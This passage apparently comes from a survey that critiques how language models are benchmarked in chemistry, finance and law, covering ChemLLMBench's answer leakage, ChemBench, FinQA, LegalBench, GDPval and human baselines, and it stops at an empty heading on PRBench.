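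Chance matters for reagent selection too. The data come from 5,760 Suzuki reactions with different starting materials, bases, solvents and ligands (molecules that attach to the metal catalyst). For ligands, a model gets credit if its choice is in the better half of the list, so a random choice succeeds about half the time, and GPT-4's 53.4% is no evidence of skill. Its 52.6% on solvents is more impressive, because a random choice among the four used would succeed about a quarter of the time. But a model that always chose the same solvent might do as well if that solvent was usually the best. Guo and colleagues had no trained program to compare with, so they had little support for describing these results as competitive.

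### Properties named in the prompt

GPT-4 did best at predicting properties. On the HIV dataset, its accuracy was 99.6%, against 87% for the statistical program XGBoost. Guo and colleagues write that GPT models beat the statistical programs on F1 in four of the five datasets, but their table shows this for only three. These are HIV and two toxicity datasets, Tox21 and ClinTox, the second of which concerns drugs that failed clinical trials because they were toxic.

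The ChemLLMBench paper gives two explanations for the near-perfect scores. One is that the prompt named the property in words, such as "inhibit HIV replication", while the statistical programs received only the molecule's structure. This advantage is legitimate, because a chemist also knows which property is being predicted, and using that knowledge is part of the skill.

The other explanation is that the prompts contained information close to the answer. The HIV prompts included the result of an activity test, and a model that reads "confirmed active" doesn't need any chemistry to answer that the molecule inhibits HIV. The ClinTox prompts included whether US regulators had approved the drug. According to *Enhancing Molecular Property Prediction with Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), the HIV data records screening outcomes as "confirmed inactive", "active" or "moderately active",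 and ClinTox compares approved drugs with drugs that failed trials.

Guo and colleagues removed this information and tested GPT-4 again:

| Dataset and prompt | Accuracy with the information | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| HIV, no examples | 98.6% | 62.8% |
| HIV, with examples | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| ClinTox, no examples | 73.6% | 60.2% |
| ClinTox, with examples | 85.6% | 63.0% |

The HIV test set had four inactive molecules for every active one, so a program that always answered "no" would reach 80% accuracy. GPT-4 without the extra information did much worse. The F1 scores reported for ClinTox in this comparison are identical to those reported earlier for Tox21, probably by mistake, so the accuracies are safer to use.

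The blood-brain barrier dataset (BBBP) and BACE are fairer tests, since Guo and colleagues report no such information in those prompts. In the main results, GPT-4's highest accuracy was 61.4% on BBBP and 67.9% on BACE, against 85% and 81% for XGBoost. When Guo and colleagues varied the randomness of GPT-4's output, its accuracy rose to at most 69.1% and 75.7%. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Molecule Prediction Tasks* (2024) also found that language models consistently did worse than three trained programs on six datasets, including HIV, BACE and BBBP.

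*Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) measures how well a method selects molecules for laboratory testing. On the HIV and Tox21 datasets, no language model beat a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees. On Tox21, taking the forest's top choices earned a score of 0.086, while the best language model earned 0.004. The language models were recent open ones, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-5, and some had the forest's predictions in the prompt.

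The HIV problem seems to have persisted in ChemLLMBench. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all had an accuracy of 1.00 on HIV, but between 0.34 and 0.38 on BACE. The HIV prompts probably still reveal the answer, since three general models are unlikely to be perfect on one antiviral screen and worse than a coin toss on a similar question about an enzyme.

### Text scores and chemical facts

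Molecule design and captioning both use ChEBI-20, which has 33,010 molecules with descriptions. In design, the model reads a description and writes the molecule's SMILES; captioning is the reverse.

GPT-4 scored 0.816 on BLEU, which measures how many short sequences in the answer also occur in the gold text, against 0.601 for the trained program MolT5-Large. Its answers also needed fewer single-character edits to reach the gold SMILES, 21 against 42. But only 17.4% of them matched the gold molecule exactly, against 29.0% for MolT5-Large, which also scored slightly higher on structural similarity, measured with fingerprints. Exact match and structural similarity are much better measures here than text overlap, because a one-character error can turn ethanol into methanol.

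Exact match can still be unfair because, as Guo and colleagues note, a different molecule may fit the description. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the description gives the ring, the attached groups and their positions, which determine how the atoms connect. But the gold SMILES also specifies which side of a double bond a group is on, which the description doesn't mention. A model that chose the other side would fit the description but score zero if the script compared that detail.

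Captions are scored numerically only by their text overlap with a gold caption, so false captions can score high. One test item is magnesium-25, a form of magnesium with 13 neutrons. The gold caption gives its atomic mass, natural abundance and nuclear spin. Davinci-003 wrote the same sentence but got all three numbers wrong. Its caption still shares 19 of 22 words with the gold caption, for a ROUGE-L of 0.86. GPT-4 without examples correctly explained that the atom has 13 neutrons, but in its own words, which overlap little with the gold caption.

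Guo and colleagues saw this weakness and had chemists highlight statements that violated chemical facts, without scoring the captions. They show results for only 12 captions, written by four systems for three molecules, and don't say how many chemists took part. MolT5-Large made more false statements than GPT-4 prompted with examples, although their text scores were close.

Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of GPT-4's excellent ability to explain, but three molecules are too few to support that conclusion. For one of the three, GPT-4 described an 11-carbon fatty acid where the gold caption has a 12-carbon one, so a chemist who relied on GPT-4's caption would have the wrong substance.

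### Later models on the same tasks

ChemLLMBench is still in use. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LatentChem*, used it as one of four tests for a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written steps. Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed later results. Their model, Chem-R, has 8 billion parameters and trained on chemistry data before learning to reason step by step. The scores below are shares of correct answers, except for captioning, and the two ChEBI tasks use 3,300 test items instead of 100:

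| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Chem-R | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES to name | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Name to SMILES | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Reaction product | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Retrosynthesis | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Yield, high or not | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Molecule design | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
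| Captioning (BLEU-4) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Gemini's score for predicting reaction products is 0.35 in the detailed results but 0.04 in Wang and colleagues' summary. The higher figure is more plausible because it is close to DeepSeek-R1's score, and Gemini did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 on retrosynthesis.

Reasoning models improved most on tasks that require working with structures. Gemini correctly predicted about a third of reaction products, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4 without examples in 2023. But Gemini scored only 0.04 on captioning, far below the 0.365 that GPT-4 reached with similar captions in the prompt. The general models appear to have been tested without worked examples, and a model that hasn't seen ChEBI's set phrases can't be expected to reproduce them. The gap between Gemini's 0.04 and Chem-R's 0.41 is therefore weak evidence of which model describes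 molecules better.

Wang and colleagues also had chemistry PhDs rate 50 random responses from each of four models. The raters did not know which model wrote each response. For chemical soundness, Chem-R averaged 4.75 out of 5, Gemini 3.95, DeepSeek-R1 3.45 and ether0 2.15. The raters judged reasoning, not captions in particular, but Gemini's rating is hard to reconcile with the idea that it can barely describe a molecule.

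Chem-R trained on up to 920,734 examples of each kind of task. *CHEMSETS* criticises developers across the field for usually testing new models on the tasks those models trained for and comparing them with models that trained on other tasks. Chem-R's lead over Gemini is therefore mostly evidence that specialised training works, much like FinMA's lead on FinBen's sentiment task. Chem-R did generalise to some extent, doing much better than its base model on four tasks it had not trained for, which involve modifying a molecule to improve a property. On solubility, for example, the success rate rose from 10% to 83%.

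Specialised training isn't enough for good scores on every task, however. On yield prediction, ether0 scored 0.03. Random yes-or-no answers would score much higher, so the scoring script probably couldn't parse most of its replies, a problem that also affected some legal models on LawBench.

*RetroDFM-R* (2025) describes a model trained specifically to reason about retrosynthesis. The model writes out possible reactions, conditions and alternative routes. A chemist can check this reasoning more easily than a bare SMILES string, which helps when a benchmark accepts only one route.

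### Did the models memorise the answers?

Contamination is a risk here too, because ChemLLMBench's databases and questions are all public. Memorisation can't have helped GPT-4 much on the naming tasks, because it did so badly on them. GPT-5's results on newly added molecules show that at least part of the later improvement on names didn't come from memorisation.

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, tested whether nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families had memorised values from three other MoleculeNet datasets. These datasets cover solubility, how molecules divide between water and a fatty solvent, and the energy that holds a molecule together. To check their method, the researchers also included values that the models had almost certainly seen, such as atomic masses from Wikipedia, and a 2025 antiviral dataset that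 was too new to be in the training data.

The study found no evidence that the models recalled values word for word from the three older datasets. But the largest models had useful general knowledge. Without any examples, their solubility predictions correlated with the measured values at about 0.85 to 0.90. Adding 60 examples made predictions worse about half the time, while 1,000 examples usually helped the largest models. Even the best results did not beat established programs trained on molecular graphs.

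Busch and colleagues also hid information in steps, first replacing the property's name with "molecular property", then rescaling the numbers, and finally swapping the SMILES symbols for other characters. This separates knowledge of solubility from skill at finding patterns in examples. ChemLLMBench's HIV comparison can't separate the two, because removing the words from the prompt may have taken away both the property's name and the test result.

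### Tests of molecular structure

Newer tests often compute the correct answers from a molecule's structure instead of using databases of human-written answers. *MolecularIQ* (2026) checks answers against molecular graphs, and *MolP2SBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out a molecule's structure from its properties. Computed answers avoid disagreements between databases, and researchers can generate new questions if the old ones might have leaked.

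Runcie and colleagues asked GPT-5 to count the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms in a molecule. It answered 92.2% correctly from SMILES and 82.7% from systematic names. It did much worse when asked to write a new molecule that met certain conditions, such as its number of rings and the distances between atoms. On this task, 64.0% of its SMILES answers were correct, and only 42% were correct for molecules with two fused rings, which share a bond.

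Most of these errors came from the notation. Runcie and colleagues designed a format called MolJSON, which lists a molecule's atoms and then its bonds. With MolJSON, GPT-5 got 95.3% of the new molecules right, and 92% of those with fused rings. It correctly converted 92.3% of SMILES strings to MolJSON, but only 43.5% to names.

Models are also becoming less sensitive to how someone writes a SMILES string. In a test in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.949 on standard SMILES and 0.936 on randomly reordered ones, a difference well within sampling error. When answering without reasoning first, another small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 0.795 to 0.705.

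A poor score on ChemLLMBench's SMILES tasks can therefore reflect trouble writing the notation as well as ignorance of chemistry. A laboratory using a language model can avoid some of that trouble by asking for a list of atoms and bonds and having ordinary software convert it to SMILES. The laboratory would still have to check whether the proposed molecule does what the chemist wants, which none of these tests measures.

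## Questions written by specialists and also answered by people

None of the four benchmarks came with a human baseline, the score of people who answer the same items as the models. Zhong and colleagues measured one for the Chinese exam questions that LawBench reuses, and researchers in finance and chemistry have measured them for questions that specialists wrote to test models.

### LegalBench

The main example in law, *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), has no human baseline, but lawyers had an unusually large part in making it. The organisers published a call for tasks in August 2022 and spread it through mailing lists and conferences on law and computing. They wanted tasks that lawyers would find either useful in practice or interesting as a test of legal reasoning, and they checked each submission for legal correctness and validity as a task. Contributors became co-authors,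 and the paper's 40 authors include legal academics, practitioners and computer scientists.

LegalBench has 162 tasks from 36 sources. Contributors wrote some of the tasks. Others use data that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research and never released, and the rest are public datasets that the team rewrote as prompts. The task types mostly follow a scheme that American law students use in exam answers: spot the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion.

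| Type of reasoning | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the issue | 17 | Does a post on a legal advice forum raise a question about public benefits? |
| Recalling the rule | 5 | What are the four requirements for certifying a class action in US federal court? |
| Applying the rule and reaching a conclusion | 12 | Which body of law governs this contract? |
| Interpreting a text | 118 | Does this clause let one party audit the other's books? |
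| Understanding legal argument | 10 | Does this sentence from a court opinion define a term? |

The prompt for the contracts task states that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a set of commercial rules that American states have adopted, governs the sale of movable goods, while the common law governs contracts for real estate and services. The model is then given a contract in which Alice agrees to sell her bike to Bob for $50, and has to identify which law applies. The correct answer is the UCC, because a bike is movable.

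Guha and colleagues also use the twelve tasks of this type to grade explanations. They mark whether an explanation is free of errors, such as a misstated rule or fact, and whether it contains any analysis. A model that repeats the rule and the facts and then gives the right conclusion has made no error, but it gets no credit for analysis unless it also draws an inference, such as that a bike is a good. Each task comes with an answer guide that lists the inferences a grader should look for. LawBench's scripts check only the final answer.

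Specialists' work is spread unevenly across the 162 tasks. Four existing collections of contracts, merger agreements and privacy policies supply 95 of the 118 interpretation tasks, so an average over all the tasks mostly reflects how well a model classifies clauses. The answer is yes or no in 112 tasks. The smallest tasks have 50 items, so a score of 50% on one of them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

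Guha and colleagues included only questions with an objectively correct answer, and acknowledge that LegalBench doesn't help with questions on which "reasonable minds may differ". Clients often pay lawyers for advice on such questions. The tasks also leave out long documents, and none takes one set of facts through all four steps, as a law exam would.

The team tested 20 language models and no lawyers, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Almost any American lawyer would get the bike question right, but few could answer another task's questions about citizenship rules around the world without looking them up. A score of 80% could therefore be poor on one task and better than any lawyer's on the other. The organisers vetted and accepted the gold answers, but this can't replace a baseline because it doesn't show whether other lawyers would reach the same answers independently.

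### FinQA: questions written with their calculations

FinQA, a set of questions about company reports that FinBen reuses, did include such a check. For *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals in the United States, including accountants and people with MBAs, through the freelance marketplace Upwork. Over about eight weeks, they wrote 8,281 questions on pages from the earnings reports of large American companies, earning about $2 a question. For each question, they also entered the calculation in up to five steps and marked the sentences or table rows it uses.

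One page comes from a report by Garmin, which makes navigation devices. The question is how the number of shares vested changed from 2005 to 2006, "considering the weighted average fair value of options". An employee's shares or options vest when the employee gains full rights to them. The text of the page gives the total fair value of the shares vested as $9,413 in 2006 and $8,249 in 2005, apparently in thousands. A table gives the average fair value of an option as $20.01 in 2006 and $9.48 in 2005. The gold calculation has three steps:

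9,413 / 20.01 = 470.4

8,249 / 9.48 = 870.1

470.4 − 870.1 = −399.7

The model has to find numbers in two places and realise that dividing a total value by a value per option gives a number of options. But an accountant could object to the gold answer. The $20.01 is the average value of the options Garmin granted in 2006. Options usually vest over several years, so most of those that vested in 2006 were probably granted earlier, when each was worth less. Dividing each year's total by the previous year's average gives a fall of about 140 instead of 400. The gold answer comes from the calculation the question's writer had in mind, so a model with a better grasp of stock options could be marked wrong.

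Chen and colleagues score the final number and the steps separately, and one of the model errors they print shows why both matter. The question is by what percentage the total fair value of a company's unvested shares changed. There were 762 shares at an average of $42 in 2009, and 713 at $42 in 2010. The gold calculation multiplies shares by value for each year and compares the totals, which gives a fall of 6.4%. The model compared only the numbers of shares, a wrong method that gave the right answer only because the average value hadn't changed.

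### Who answered the FinQA questions

Chen and colleagues hired two more finance professionals through Upwork and sampled 200 items for them. The professionals got 92.25% and 90.06% of the final answers right, an average of 91.16%, and averaged 87.49% on the steps. These scores would be multiples of 0.5% if all 200 items had been scored, so the researchers probably left some out.

The same team also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $2 a question. These workers needed a good record on the site but no background in finance. They averaged 50.68%, even with the report page in front of them. The large gap between them and the finance professionals is good evidence that FinQA tests a skill most people lack. FinQANet, the best model the team trained in 2021, scored 61.24%.

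The professionals and FinQANet worked from the same kind of material, but FinQANet had also trained on 6,251 questions with their calculations. Like the models that FLUE fine-tuned, it could learn the question writers' habits. The professionals had less chance to do so, and some of the 9% of their answers marked wrong may be reasonable alternatives to the writer's.

Chen and colleagues treat the 91% as an upper bound on human performance, but it comes from two freelancers paid by the question, and a careful analyst with more time might do better. The questions are also simpler than most financial analysis. The team excluded pages with more than one table and tables with more than 20 rows, and 59% of the questions need only one calculation step. A model that scores 92% has matched two professionals at short calculations on a page that someone else selected. An analyst would first have to find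 the right page and decide which calculation to do.

### Audits of the gold answers

Specialists make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter more as models improve. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 model errors on FinQA and attributed 7 to questions or gold answers that were wrong, incomplete or ambiguous. It classed most of the rest as faulty logic, but some of these were disputes over convention. In one case, the model gave the difference between two values with its sign, while the gold answer ignored the sign.

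If a model answers 85% of the questions correctly and 7% of its errors come from faulty items, those items lower its score by only about one point. For a model that made few mistakes of its own, they would account for most of the remaining errors, so a near-perfect score would suggest contamination, as on the PhraseBank. The review probably missed some faulty items, because it covered only answers that the script had marked wrong and so left out any where the model made the same mistake as the question's writer.

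Newer projects put more work into checking their questions. For *FinanceReasoning* (2025), eight graduate students and two holders of the CFA, a professional qualification in investment analysis, spent three months reviewing the problems. Two students reviewed each problem, and the CFA holders settled disagreements.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used models to find mistakes in its gold answers. The researchers ran several models on their questions about company reports, reviewed every answer that the automatic judge had marked wrong, and corrected the gold answer when the human annotator was at fault. This is an efficient way to find errors, but it tends to raise the models' scores because it finds mainly the mistakes that lowered them. The paper compares the results with a human baseline of 82.8% from an earlier study, and people's answers did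 not get the same review, so a model that scored 85% on the corrected questions would not clearly have outperformed people.

### Two benchmarks called ChemBench

Two chemistry benchmarks are called ChemBench. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) released one of them in *ChemLLM*, together with a chemistry model of the same name as the paper. It has 4,100 multiple-choice questions on nine tasks, such as predicting yields and translating between names. They chose this format to avoid text-overlap scores, which were also a weakness of ChemLLMBench's captioning task. The ChemLLM model beat GPT-4 on six of the nine tasks, but its training data covered the same nine tasks. They compared models only with other models, not with people.

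The other ChemBench, which Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, has a human baseline. It began as a daily exercise for a new research group at the University of Jena, whose leader recalls in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that everyone helped collect and review questions. The questions follow typical chemistry curricula. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) reports 2,788 questions in the published version and warns against using ChemBench as a substitute for tests of products, yields or synthetic routes.

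The group leader says the team needed a human baseline because without one it couldn't tell whether 20%, 50% or 80% was a good score. They recruited 19 chemists, including PhD students, mostly by asking colleagues. The chemists answered questions from ChemBench-Mini, a 236-question subset, on a website that drew the molecules, because most chemists don't read SMILES easily.

The chemists could use Google or chemistry software for some of the questions, according to Körner's university press release, *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*. The models had to answer from memory. This favoured the chemists, so it can't explain why the best models beat them. The team also tested two systems that could use tools, and these did worse than the best models without tools. That suggests the questions depend more on knowledge and reasoning than on looking things up, although the systems with tools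 may have done worse because they used weaker models.

Many models outscored the PhD students. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, a report on the preprint, says models were ahead in every topic. Jena's group leader calls them "superhuman" on these tests and compares them to a student who does twice as well as others in exams. The same post also concludes that chemistry departments should reconsider what their exams are for if a model can pass them so easily.

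### Confident wrong answers

The Jena team also compared how well models and chemists judged whether their own answers were right. A model's confidence is useful if it matches the model's accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 answers it rates as 90% certain are right. A chemist can then focus on checking the doubtful ones. According to Körner, the chemists sometimes admitted that they couldn't answer with certainty, while the best models often gave wrong answers very confidently.

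Confident errors were particularly noticeable on questions about NMR spectra, which chemists use to work out a molecule's structure. A model could score higher than the chemists on average and still be harder to work with, because its tone didn't show which answers needed checking. Accuracy scores don't reflect this difficulty, since they count a confident error the same as an "I don't know".

These findings concern models from 2024 and earlier, and some abilities have improved a great deal since. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, gave models simulated NMR data for small molecules. Three models that reason before answering identified 73% to 94% of the molecules, compared with 20% to 30% for models that don't. But higher accuracy doesn't by itself mean that a model expresses less confidence when its answer is wrong.

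### Signs of saturation in ChemBench

A benchmark saturates when it stops separating better models from worse ones, which can happen at scores well below 100%. On an earlier version of the Jena ChemBench, GPT-4o scored 61% and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 64%. But on ChemIQ, from the 2025 study by Runcie and colleagues, models without reasoning scored between 3% and 7%, and reasoning models scored between 50% and 57%.

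Question format probably accounts for some of the difference. About 93% of the questions in that version of ChemBench were multiple choice, so a model could often get the answer by eliminating the other options. That isn't possible with ChemIQ's 816 short-answer questions.

The mix of topics also affects the scores. Of the 2,634 questions in that version, 1,000 asked which of two molecules medicinal chemists would prefer, 675 were about toxicity and safety, and only 429 were about organic chemistry. The gold answer to a preference question is just a chemist's choice, and even published models did poorly on these questions. If GPT-4o and o1 both guessed on them, their overall scores of 61% and 64% would mean about 68% and 73% on everything else. The preference questions would then have narrowed the gap between the models from about 5 points to 3.

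Small samples also hide differences between models. On ChemBench-Mini, another study found no difference between o1 and two versions of its successor o3-mini. The test has 236 questions, too few to detect modest improvements because the margin of error is up to 6 points. In *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (2026), a system of cooperating agents with chemistry tools got 61% on ChemBench, three points below o1. A laboratory choosing between these systems would learn little from their ChemBench scores.

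### ChemEval and ChemInsight

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected in *ChemEval* that ChemLLMBench relies on public datasets without expert review. Their 42 tasks range from answering textbook questions to reading research papers to predicting reactions. Chemists wrote questions from textbooks, papers and laboratory data, and the team added public data. Experts also reviewed the models' proposed synthetic routes by hand, which should be fairer than ChemLLMBench's exact matching.

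ChemEval compared twelve models but included no chemists. General models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were best at reading papers, while chemistry models were better with molecules. But most of the tasks have only 20 items, so a score of 50% on one of these tasks has a margin of error of about 22 points. ChemEval is therefore more useful for showing which kinds of task are hard than for ranking models on any single task.

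In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested both models and people on 203 questions written by specialists. The questions came in 50 groups, mostly on organic chemistry, and their answers couldn't be found by searching chemical databases. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, earned 27.8% of the points, and the human experts earned 36.3%. Hu and colleagues define experts as chemistry majors at top universities, so the 36.3% probably comes from students. An experienced organic chemist might score much higher, and a chemist from another field might score lower.

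Gemini 3 Pro is a generation older than the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap of 8.5 points may already have closed. The gap also partly reflects notation, since differences in how well models answered in SMILES explain about 82% of the variation in their overall scores. Chemists can draw a molecule in a program that writes the SMILES string for them.

ChemInsight has a second score that comes closer to how professionals judge a solution. In 23 of the 50 groups, the questions build on each other, and the researchers reward a model for getting to the end:

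depth score = 2 × points earned × sin³(πω / 2)

Here ω is the share of the group that the model completed. In a group worth 6 points, a model that earns 3 gets a depth score of 2.1, while one that earns all 6 gets 12, so doubling the points raises the depth score almost sixfold. This fits work in which a half-finished synthesis has little value, but the exact curve is the researchers' choice. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned almost the same share of points, 21.5% and 21.2%, but GPT-5 had the higher depth score, 6.9% against 5.9%.

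### What "above the average expert" means

A majority vote among experts can score much higher than the experts do on average. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of questions about explanations in chemistry papers, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3%. At least five of the eight chose the gold answer on 94% of the questions, so a majority vote would have scored at least 94%.

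The chemists' mistakes were mostly individual slips. On the 414 questions that two or three of them got wrong, they usually picked different wrong answers. In a workplace, a colleague would catch many such errors. A model that scored 80% would do better than the average chemist but much worse than a small team whose members checked each other's answers.

A model with a higher average score than chemists could still fail on questions that they answer correctly. Of GPT-5.4's 140 errors, 125 were on questions that at least five of the eight chemists had answered correctly. A professional who relies on such a model needs to know where it makes errors that experts don't.

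ChemExplain warns against comparing the chemists' 73.3% directly with its model results. The chemists answered without seeing the source papers, because the test was meant to check whether the question and the drawn structure were enough to identify the answer. This is a sound use of a human baseline, but it was not designed to compare people with models. A low human score can mean that a question is hard or badly written, or that the answerer lacks a document the writer had.

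ChemBench covers fields from organic chemistry to toxicology, so a polymer chemist would be answering mostly outside that specialty. A language model has been trained on text about all of these fields. Its lead over such a chemist shows that it has broad knowledge, which is useful when nobody else is available to ask, but not that it knows more about polymers. To test that, researchers would have to compare it with specialists in each topic, and 19 chemists are too few for a reliable average in each.

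### From exam questions to laboratory decisions

Models that do well on questions with known answers don't always make good choices about experiments. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) found that leading models did reasonably well on basic questions about small molecules, but the strongest were only modestly better than chance at predicting reaction outcomes. On choosing a catalyst, the differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise. The models had no access to a laboratory or to the results of related experiments, which a chemist would normally consult.

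*FrontierScience* (2026) has a similar divide. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on questions in the style of science olympiads and 25% on research problems. Another model grades each research problem out of ten points, using a list of criteria. The two scores are on different scales, so the 52-point gap doesn't measure how much harder the research problems are.

More recent models have improved quickly. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench in November 2026. The benchmark has 99 questions, most of them set at some point in a real research project, drawn from 117 papers and patents. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available marks, compared with 58.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. One question required the model to assemble a molecule from given parts and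 keep a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra, another recent model, got it right in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, producing a ring of only 15 atoms.

GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4% of the marks for assembling structures but only about half for choosing between compounds and for predicting numerical properties. One question is about three related compounds that block PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer research. The model has to predict how strongly each one works in cells, how easily it crosses a cell barrier and how fast liver enzymes break it down. Later experiments showed that compound 23 blocked the protein at a lower concentration, while compound 24 crossed the barrier more easily and broke down more slowly.

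A medicinal chemist would then have to decide which of those advantages mattered more for the drug. OpenAI cautions that the scores can't show whether a model would discover new drugs or improve laboratory decisions, and that the models may have already seen the published material.

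## Work products graded by practitioners

Clients and employers mostly pay lawyers, analysts and chemists for longer pieces of work, such as a memo, a financial model or a research plan. Two good memos on the same question may share few sentences, so a script can't grade them against a single gold answer. Test makers use two other methods. In a blind comparison, professionals choose the better of two unlabelled versions, one by a model and one by a colleague. With a rubric, a grader checks the work against a list of criteria, often with different weights.

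Four tests from 2025 and 2026 have published methods and cover law, finance or both. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. For Scale AI's *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), lawyers and finance professionals wrote questions with detailed rubrics. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to work through a project's files and emails. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) sets similar tasks based on the work of large law firms (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). It began with 1,250 tasks and now has 1,749, according to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*.

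| | GDPval | PRBench | APEX-Agents | Harvey LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker and its business | OpenAI, sells AI models | Scale AI, sells training data and evaluations | Mercor, supplies experts to AI developers | Harvey, sells AI tools to law firms |
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 600 in finance, 500 in law | 160 each in law, investment banking and consulting | 1,749 public, 120 private |
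| Who wrote them | Professionals averaging 14 years' experience | 182 lawyers and finance professionals | 256 professionals averaging 12.9 years' experience | Practising lawyers |
| Marking | Better than, as good as or worse than a professional's version | 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to 10 | 1 to 10 criteria, all required | About 60 criteria, all required |
| Grader | Professionals | A language model | A language model | Two or three language models |
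| Highest published result | 47.6% wins or ties (2025) | 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law, on the harder tasks (2025) | 24.0% of tasks passed (January 2026) | 27.1% of tasks passed (November 2026) |

All four makers have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI sells some of the models it tested. Scale AI and Mercor supply expert-made training data, and a low score suggests that models need more of it.

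### GDPval's blind comparisons

Each GDPval task consists of a request, any files it needs, and a professional's finished work. Each model produced three versions of every task. For the 220 public tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared these versions with the professional's work. Each comparison took more than an hour, and three graders judged each version.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and GPT-5 about 39%. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work. But a win rate doesn't show how bad the losing versions were, so they had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. About 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and another 26% were unfit for use. Nearly half were acceptable but weaker than the professional's version, and the new experts preferred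 GPT-5's version in 23%. If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, roughly 2% of its deliverables were catastrophic and another 16% were unusable.

The 23% also shows how much graders differ. Patwardhan and colleagues scored agreement between two graders as 1 if they gave the same verdict, 0 if they preferred opposite versions, and 0.5 if only one called a tie. Professionals averaged 71%, while two people who picked a winner at random would score 50%, or about 56% if they also called ties at random. Preferences between good pieces of work are partly a matter of taste, and taste affected the ranking here. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly, which a law firm might care about more.

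The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself, so graders may have guessed which version came from a model.

GDPval's public set has only five tasks per occupation. Using more graders reduces the effect of one person's taste, but a 50% win rate on five legal tasks still has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points. GDPval is therefore much better evidence about office work in general than about lawyers' work.

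Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the time a model could save. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to judge a model's attempt, and GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to make one. If the professional tries GPT-5 once and redoes the whole task in the 61% of cases where the result isn't good enough, the average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That saves 11%, although GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than the professional. The saving could be larger if the professional could repair a weak draft instead of starting again. It could be smaller because the 404 minutes come from professionals' own estimates. Vidgen and colleagues had professionals carry out 96 APEX-Agents tasks that others had written, and the work took 1.37 hours on average against an estimate of 1.70. If GDPval's estimates were too high by the same proportion, the saving would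 fall to about 4%. The calculation also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic error that the professional doesn't notice.

Later results on these tasks compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* turns paired comparisons into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings, d, gives the stronger side's chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

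In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. The 9-point gap gives Claude Opus 5.5 a 51% chance of beating Muse Wonder Full, so the two are effectively tied. Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of the time against the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1600.

These ratings don't measure how often a professional would prefer the model's version to a colleague's. That rate is probably well above the 2025 figure of 47.6%, since the current models are several generations newer. However, *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that a language model judged an earlier version of the ranking, so a high rating may partly reflect what model judges score highly.

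### A PRBench rubric, point by point

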